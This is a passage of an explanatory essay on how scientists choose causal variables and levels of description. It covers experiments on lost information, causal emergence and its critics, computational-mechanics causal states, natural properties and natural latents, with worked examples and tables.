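Participants preferred the simpler claim only slightly. Even when humidity made no difference, the type of claim explained only about 2.5% of the variation in ratings. A second experiment, with 483 people, gave similar results when participants rated the simpler claim before seeing the detailed ones. A third, with 458 people, suggested that participants were responding to the loss of information and not just to how much each cause raised the probability of the effect.

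In the fourth experiment, participants had to make a decision. Some imagined stocking a pharmacy with headache medicines. Medicines containing Type-1 Reptol helped 85% or 98% of patients, those with Type-2 Reptol helped 70%, and those with either type of Psylo helped 1%. A manager wanted to stock every medicine that helped at least 50% of patients in one version, and at least 80% in another.

The type of Reptol doesn't matter with the 50% threshold, because both types qualify, but it does with the 80% threshold, because only Type-1 qualifies. Kinney and Lombrozo define the value of lost information as how much the expected utility of the best decision falls when the details are left out. Suppose a correct decision has a utility of 1 and a mistake has a utility of 0, and the four kinds of medicine are equally common. Someone who knows only the main ingredient will always be right with the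 50% threshold, but only three quarters of the time with the 80% threshold. Leaving out the type therefore reduces expected utility by 0 in the first case and by 0.25 per decision in the second.

The ratings followed this pattern. With the lower threshold, participants rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the same claim about Type-1 Reptol. With the higher threshold, they clearly preferred the more detailed claim, and the type of claim explained 17.5% of the variation. Kinney and Lombrozo excluded 408 people who had failed comprehension checks, leaving 372, but the results were similar when they included everyone.

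The ratings were for a summary that someone else would read, so participants might have been thinking about what would help a colleague. In the fifth experiment, 400 people therefore wrote what they had learned in their own words. They again gave simpler descriptions when the details they left out didn't affect the decision.

Kinney and Lombrozo assume that the claims people make or approve of reflect causal models in their minds. *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival account in which people make predictions by learning simple associations instead of building such models.

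### Are goal-dependent variables arbitrary?

Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, argues that two theories of the same subject could each be the best for a different scientific purpose, yet disagree about what objects exist. His two examples come from simulated causal systems and from research on how to divide the ocean into regions. He says such theories disagree because we can't observe the world's objects directly, not because of our values or the limits of our minds.

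Ludwig (2015) argues in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal* that statements about obesity, race or depression are true or false only relative to a biological, psychological or medical way of classifying people. He also argues that the choice between these classifications often depends on values other than the pursuit of truth.

Both arguments are compatible with some choices of variables being better than others. Woodward distinguishes broad goals, such as prediction or causal explanation, from a researcher's personal liking for certain variables. Once we choose a goal, the system we are studying determines which variables serve it. For example, a barometer helps us forecast storms but not prevent them, regardless of our preferences. Similarly, once the pharmacy's manager has chosen the threshold, the manager has no say in whether Type-2 Reptol meets it.

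Goals are most helpful in deciding how much detail to keep. They help less when two descriptions contain the same information, as in the example of total pay and base pay, because the value of lost information is zero when translating in either direction. A firm may find one description more convenient, but it wouldn't learn anything new by switching to the other.

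## Are the variables objective or relative to a micro-description?

A purpose can help us decide how much detail to keep, but every method for building causal variables has to start from some detailed description of the system. Someone has to decide what counts as a separate state, and usually also how to divide each state into micro-variables. The causal variables would be objective in a strong sense if different starting descriptions led to the same ones, and otherwise objective only relative to a starting description.

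### What each method starts from

| Approach | What someone has to supply | What this then determines |
|---|---|---|
| Causal feature learning | The detailed states, the target and the background conditions | Which states have the same effect |
| Exact transformation | Two models, their allowed interventions and the maps between them | Whether the models agree |
| Constructive abstraction | Two models, a division of the details into micro-variables and the map τ | Whether the summary is faithful and each macro-variable has its own group |
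| Approximate abstraction | Two models, the maps, a distance and often weights for the interventions | How large the error is |
| Natural macro-intervention | The micro-variables, the macro-variables and a population | The effect of setting a macro-variable |
| Causal representation learning | Measurements, and experiments that change the hidden variables | The hidden variables, up to some ambiguities |

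We can see how much an input matters by changing it and holding the others fixed. The results of the next few tests follow directly from the definitions.

### Changing one input at a time

Renaming the micro-states doesn't change the causal partition, because the probabilities P(T | do(i)) don't depend on what we call the states. In the storm example, we recorded the air pressure over the town and the pressure to the east. We could instead record the pressure over the town and whether the two pressures match. Both descriptions have the same four states, so the causal partition still has three cells, where the chance of a storm is 90%, 50% and 10%.

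Chalupka and colleagues define a manipulation as changing a whole image at once, so we could replace the images with serial numbers and get the same partition. Their manipulator function is less robust to this change, because we can't tell from serial numbers which images are similar.

With causal feature learning, we therefore don't have to choose between total pay and base pay. If the target is whether an employee resigns, the method groups employees the same way whether we record service and total pay or service and base pay. This works because the method treats the whole description of an employee as a single cause. But if we ask how much service and pay each contribute, we again have to choose between total pay and base pay.

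A constructive abstraction is more fragile, because each macro-variable must depend on its own separate group of micro-variables. Suppose heaters a and b are in one flat, heaters c and d are in another, and the macro-variables are the number of heaters on in each flat. The first number depends on a and b, and the second on c and d. Now replace c with a variable m that records whether a and c match. This loses no information, because we can still work out c from a and m. But the second number now depends on a, m and d. Since both numbers depend on a, the abstraction is no longer constructive.

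The heaters have 16 joint states. We can describe them with four yes-or-no variables in more than 54 billion ways, even if we ignore the order of the variables and which value we call "yes". The flats and the summary are the same in all of them.

Splitting a micro-state can change the causal partition. In the café example, a picture of cake and a picture of pie each gave an 80% chance of a visit. Suppose the owner has been using two pictures of cake equally often, and the chance is 90% with chocolate cake and 70% with carrot cake. "Cake" was then a coarse value, and setting it was an ambiguous manipulation. Listing the two cakes separately gives the causal partition four cells instead of two, because chocolate cake, carrot cake and pie have different effects. If the two cakes had the same effect, both would have stayed in the same cell as pie. We can't tell which is true from records that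 list both pictures as "cake".

The background conditions matter too, since P(T | do(i)) is an average over hidden variables such as the weather. Suppose a picture of soup gives a 10% chance of a visit on dry days and 30% on wet days, while a picture of ice cream gives 30% on dry days and 10% on wet ones. If half of days are wet, both pictures give a 20% chance and belong in the same class. If a quarter are wet, the soup gives 15% and the ice cream 25%, so they belong in different classes. Two cafés whose customers react identically could have different causal partitions because their climates differ. We could group pictures only when they have the same effect in each kind of weather, but then we would have to add the weather to our description.

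### Counting every state equally

Some theories use the micro-states to work out which level of description is causally strongest. In *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel measures causal structure by effective information. We set a system to each of its n states equally often and ask how much the choice tells us about the next state:

EI = (1/n) Σ_i D( P(next | do(i)) ‖ P̄(next) )

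P̄ is the average of the n distributions, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. Hoel compares the equal weights to a randomized trial, and points out that how often people use a light switch doesn't affect its causal connection to the bulb. He uses the term causal emergence for cases where a coarser description has more effective information than the most detailed one.

A switch that stays wherever we put it has 1 bit of effective information. If we distinguish several "off" states that all lead to the same "off" state at the next moment, the causal partition still has two cells, on and off, but the effective information of the detailed description falls.

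| Number of "off" states | Detailed description | After merging the "off" states | Causal emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | None |
| 3 | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| 7 | 0.54 bits | 1 bit | 0.46 bits |
| 99 | 0.08 bits | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses a system like the one in the third row to criticise the theory. He argues that the extra information comes from using different weights for the two descriptions. The detailed description gives "off" a weight of seven eighths, while the coarse one gives it a half. If we used the same weights for both, the detailed description would always be at least as informative, because we can work out the coarse state from the detailed one.

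Hoel later replied that weights based on the micro-states would be absurd at higher levels, because measuring the connection between a light switch and a bulb would require taking account of how many atoms each contains. That is a good reason not to let the number of micro-states fix the higher-level weights. But it's also a reason to doubt the lower-level figure, because there the weight of "off" depends on how many "off" states we chose to distinguish.

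Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, make two further objections. Hoel defines setting a macro-state as setting each of its micro-states equally often, which allows ambiguous manipulations and resolves the ambiguity arbitrarily. The results also depend on whether we group the states before or after calculating what happens over several time steps.

A laptop with a running state, a crashed state and six sleep modes illustrates both problems. Every minute, a sleeping laptop wakes up and starts running, a running laptop has a 10% chance of crashing, and a crashed laptop stays crashed. The detailed description has 0.52 bits of effective information. Merging every state except "crashed" into a single "working" state raises this to 0.95 bits, more than any other grouping.

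But a running laptop has a 10% chance of crashing in the next minute and a sleeping one has none. Hoel's definition averages over the seven working states and gives 1.4%. If the manufacturer added more sleep modes, this figure would fall, although running laptops would crash as often as before. The two-state summary predicts a 2.8% chance of a crash over two minutes, but following the detailed states for two minutes and then averaging gives 11%.

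Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revises the theory. He discards groupings that are inconsistent with the detailed dynamics, which would rule out the laptop summary. He also stops looking for a single best level, and instead follows a path from the most detailed description to coarser ones, crediting each level with what it adds. His new measure combines determinism, which is high if each state reliably leads to one next state, with specificity, which is high if different states lead to different next states. In its information-theoretic version, the definitions simplify to:

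determinism + specificity − 1 = I(C; E) / log₂ n

Here I(C; E) is the information the current state C gives about the next state E. Merging states reduces n, so the measure can rise even if the information stays the same.

Suppose we record a light switch together with a coin that someone tosses every minute. The description has four states, and the current state gives 1 bit of information about the next one, so the new measure is 1/2. If we ignore the coin, there are two states and the measure is 1. Including the irrelevant coin therefore creates causal emergence of 1/2. Under the original measure, there would be none, because effective information is 1 bit with or without the coin. Hoel gives a similar example, with two groups of four interchangeable states, and counts it as an advantage that the new measure detects emergence there.

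He still recommends equal weights, but reports that the gains also appear with the probabilities the system has when nobody intervenes. This partly answers the complaint about weights, but doesn't remove the dependence on n, the number of states someone chose to distinguish.

### States that predict their own future

An irrelevant coin makes no difference in an older theory by the physicists Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore. *What Is a Macrostate?* asks whether the large-scale states of thermodynamics are facts about matter or reflections of our ignorance. It answers that they are both, because we choose what to observe and the physics then determines the states.

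Suppose we film balls rolling at various constant speeds and record only their positions. A ball's current position isn't enough to predict where it will be next, but its last two positions are. Shalizi and Moore therefore group histories of observations instead of single observations. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything we might observe later:

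P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

For the balls, each causal state is a combination of position and velocity. We began by measuring position and had to add velocity because of how the balls move. In general, the causal states are the coarsest grouping of histories that keeps all their information about future observations. This grouping is unique, apart from exceptions of measure zero. Once we know the current causal state, earlier history adds nothing to our predictions.

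Grouping histories can also remove distinctions. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules behave the same when turned end over end. If a researcher recorded which end pointed up, that record would predict nothing, so histories that differed only in this respect would share a causal state. So would histories that differed only in how a freshly tossed coin had landed.

The theory also passes the relabelling test. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, measuring pressure and volume gives the same macrostates as measuring temperature and entropy. But different observables can lead to different causal states. If we measure a fluid's density at many points, we need local variables to predict those densities, but predicting only the overall average may take far fewer variables. Shalizi and Moore think neither description is more objective, because the two answer different questions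 and nothing in nature makes one question preferable.

They do offer a way to compare levels, by the share of the information in a state that is relevant to its future. For a cubic centimetre of argon, this share is 87% for the internal energy when predicting a millisecond ahead, and 50% for the full molecular state when predicting a nanosecond ahead. They don't know why a few variables, such as temperature, are useful for almost every kind of matter.

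Despite their name, causal states are about prediction, not intervention. High and low barometer readings predict different weather, so they could belong to different causal states even though moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Chalupka and colleagues based causal feature learning partly on the same theory and added the distinction between observing a state and setting it.

### Could one description of the details be privileged?

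The philosopher David Lewis argued that some properties are perfectly natural. Things that share such a property genuinely resemble each other. Physics tries to discover these properties, which plausibly include mass and charge. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply we can define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. On this view, "green" is more natural than "grue" even for people who grew up saying "grue".

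If Lewis is right, the description that a complete physics would give is an objective place to start. This is hard to use in practice, because definitions of total pay and base pay in terms of fundamental particles would be immensely long, and nobody could work out which was simpler. Even in physics, we can often describe the same system in several ways.

Suppose two weights of mass 1 sit in a row between two walls. A spring of stiffness k joins each weight to the nearest wall, and a spring of stiffness c joins the weights to each other. If x₁ and x₂ are their distances from their resting places, and ″ marks acceleration, then:

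- x₁″ = −kx₁ + c(x₂ − x₁)
- x₂″ = −kx₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)

We can also use the sum of the distances, s = x₁ + x₂, and the difference, d = x₁ − x₂:

- s″ = −ks
- d″ = −(k + 2c)d

The weights affect each other, but the sum and the difference don't. Physicists use both descriptions, and the equations don't make mass or distance more natural in one than in the other.

Locality gives us a reason to prefer x₁ and x₂ to s and d. Each of x₁ and x₂ describes a single weight, which responds only to the springs that touch it, while s and d each depend on both weights. The same reasoning supports dividing the atmosphere into regions and a brain into small volumes. But it doesn't determine how small the regions should be, or whether to describe a fluid by its particles or by its regions, since both descriptions are local. It also doesn't help with variables such as inflation, which have no location.

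Another proposal relies on how systems change. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that changes usually affect only a few of a system's causal mechanisms. With good variables, most changes should therefore alter only a few equations. If we stiffen the spring between the first weight and its wall, only the equation for x₁ changes in the position description, while the equations for s and d both change. This favours the positions. But stiffening the middle spring favours s and d, because it changes the equations for both x₁ and x₂ but only the equation for d.

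This test uses evidence about the world, unlike a preference for fewer arrows. But its result depends on which springs tend to change, just as the variables recovered from experiments depend on what the experimenters changed. We could add a variable for the force in each spring, so that stiffening any spring would alter only one equation. That would strengthen the case for a local description, but we would have to choose a new list of variables before applying the test.

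### Variables that different observers would share

Even without a privileged description, observers with different concepts might agree on certain variables. People learn new words from only a few examples, and separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar representations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that would guarantee such agreement.

They divide what we observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and call an unobserved variable Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

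1. Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
2. Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can measure it in any part of the container, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one part by examining those in a distant part.

Suppose Alice's model contains a natural latent Λ, and Bob's contains some variable M that meets the mediation condition. If they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's. In the exact case, the proof is short:

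1. By redundancy, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know M, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too.
3. Two independent quantities can be certain to be equal only if both are constant.
4. So once we know M, Λ has only one possible value.

If M is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same variable under different labels. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a variable guaranteed to be a function of whatever Bob uses must satisfy the redundancy condition. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as M, since each trivially meets the mediation condition, so the variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

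The conditions don't have to hold exactly. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then tosses the same coin another 1,000 times. Knowing the results of the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails was more common in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

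Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ have something in common that we can determine from either one alone, and are otherwise independent. The conditions also concern probabilities, not interventions, so a natural latent needn't be a cause of anything we want to change.

Renaming the states of X₁ or X₂ does not change the result, but dividing the observations differently can. Suppose we visit two fields in the morning and again in the evening, and record the soil and the weather each time. Each field keeps its soil all day, and both fields always have the same weather. The two soils, the morning weather and the evening weather are independent of one another.

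| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| North field | Clay, rain | Clay, sun |
| South field | Sand, rain | Sand, sun |

If X₁ is the morning visit and X₂ is the evening visit, the natural latent is the pair of soils, because that is all the two visits have in common. If X₁ is the north field and X₂ is the south field, the natural latent is the day's weather. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some division, and usually imagine the parts as separate in space or time. Both divisions here are of that kind, and observers who tried both would find both variables.
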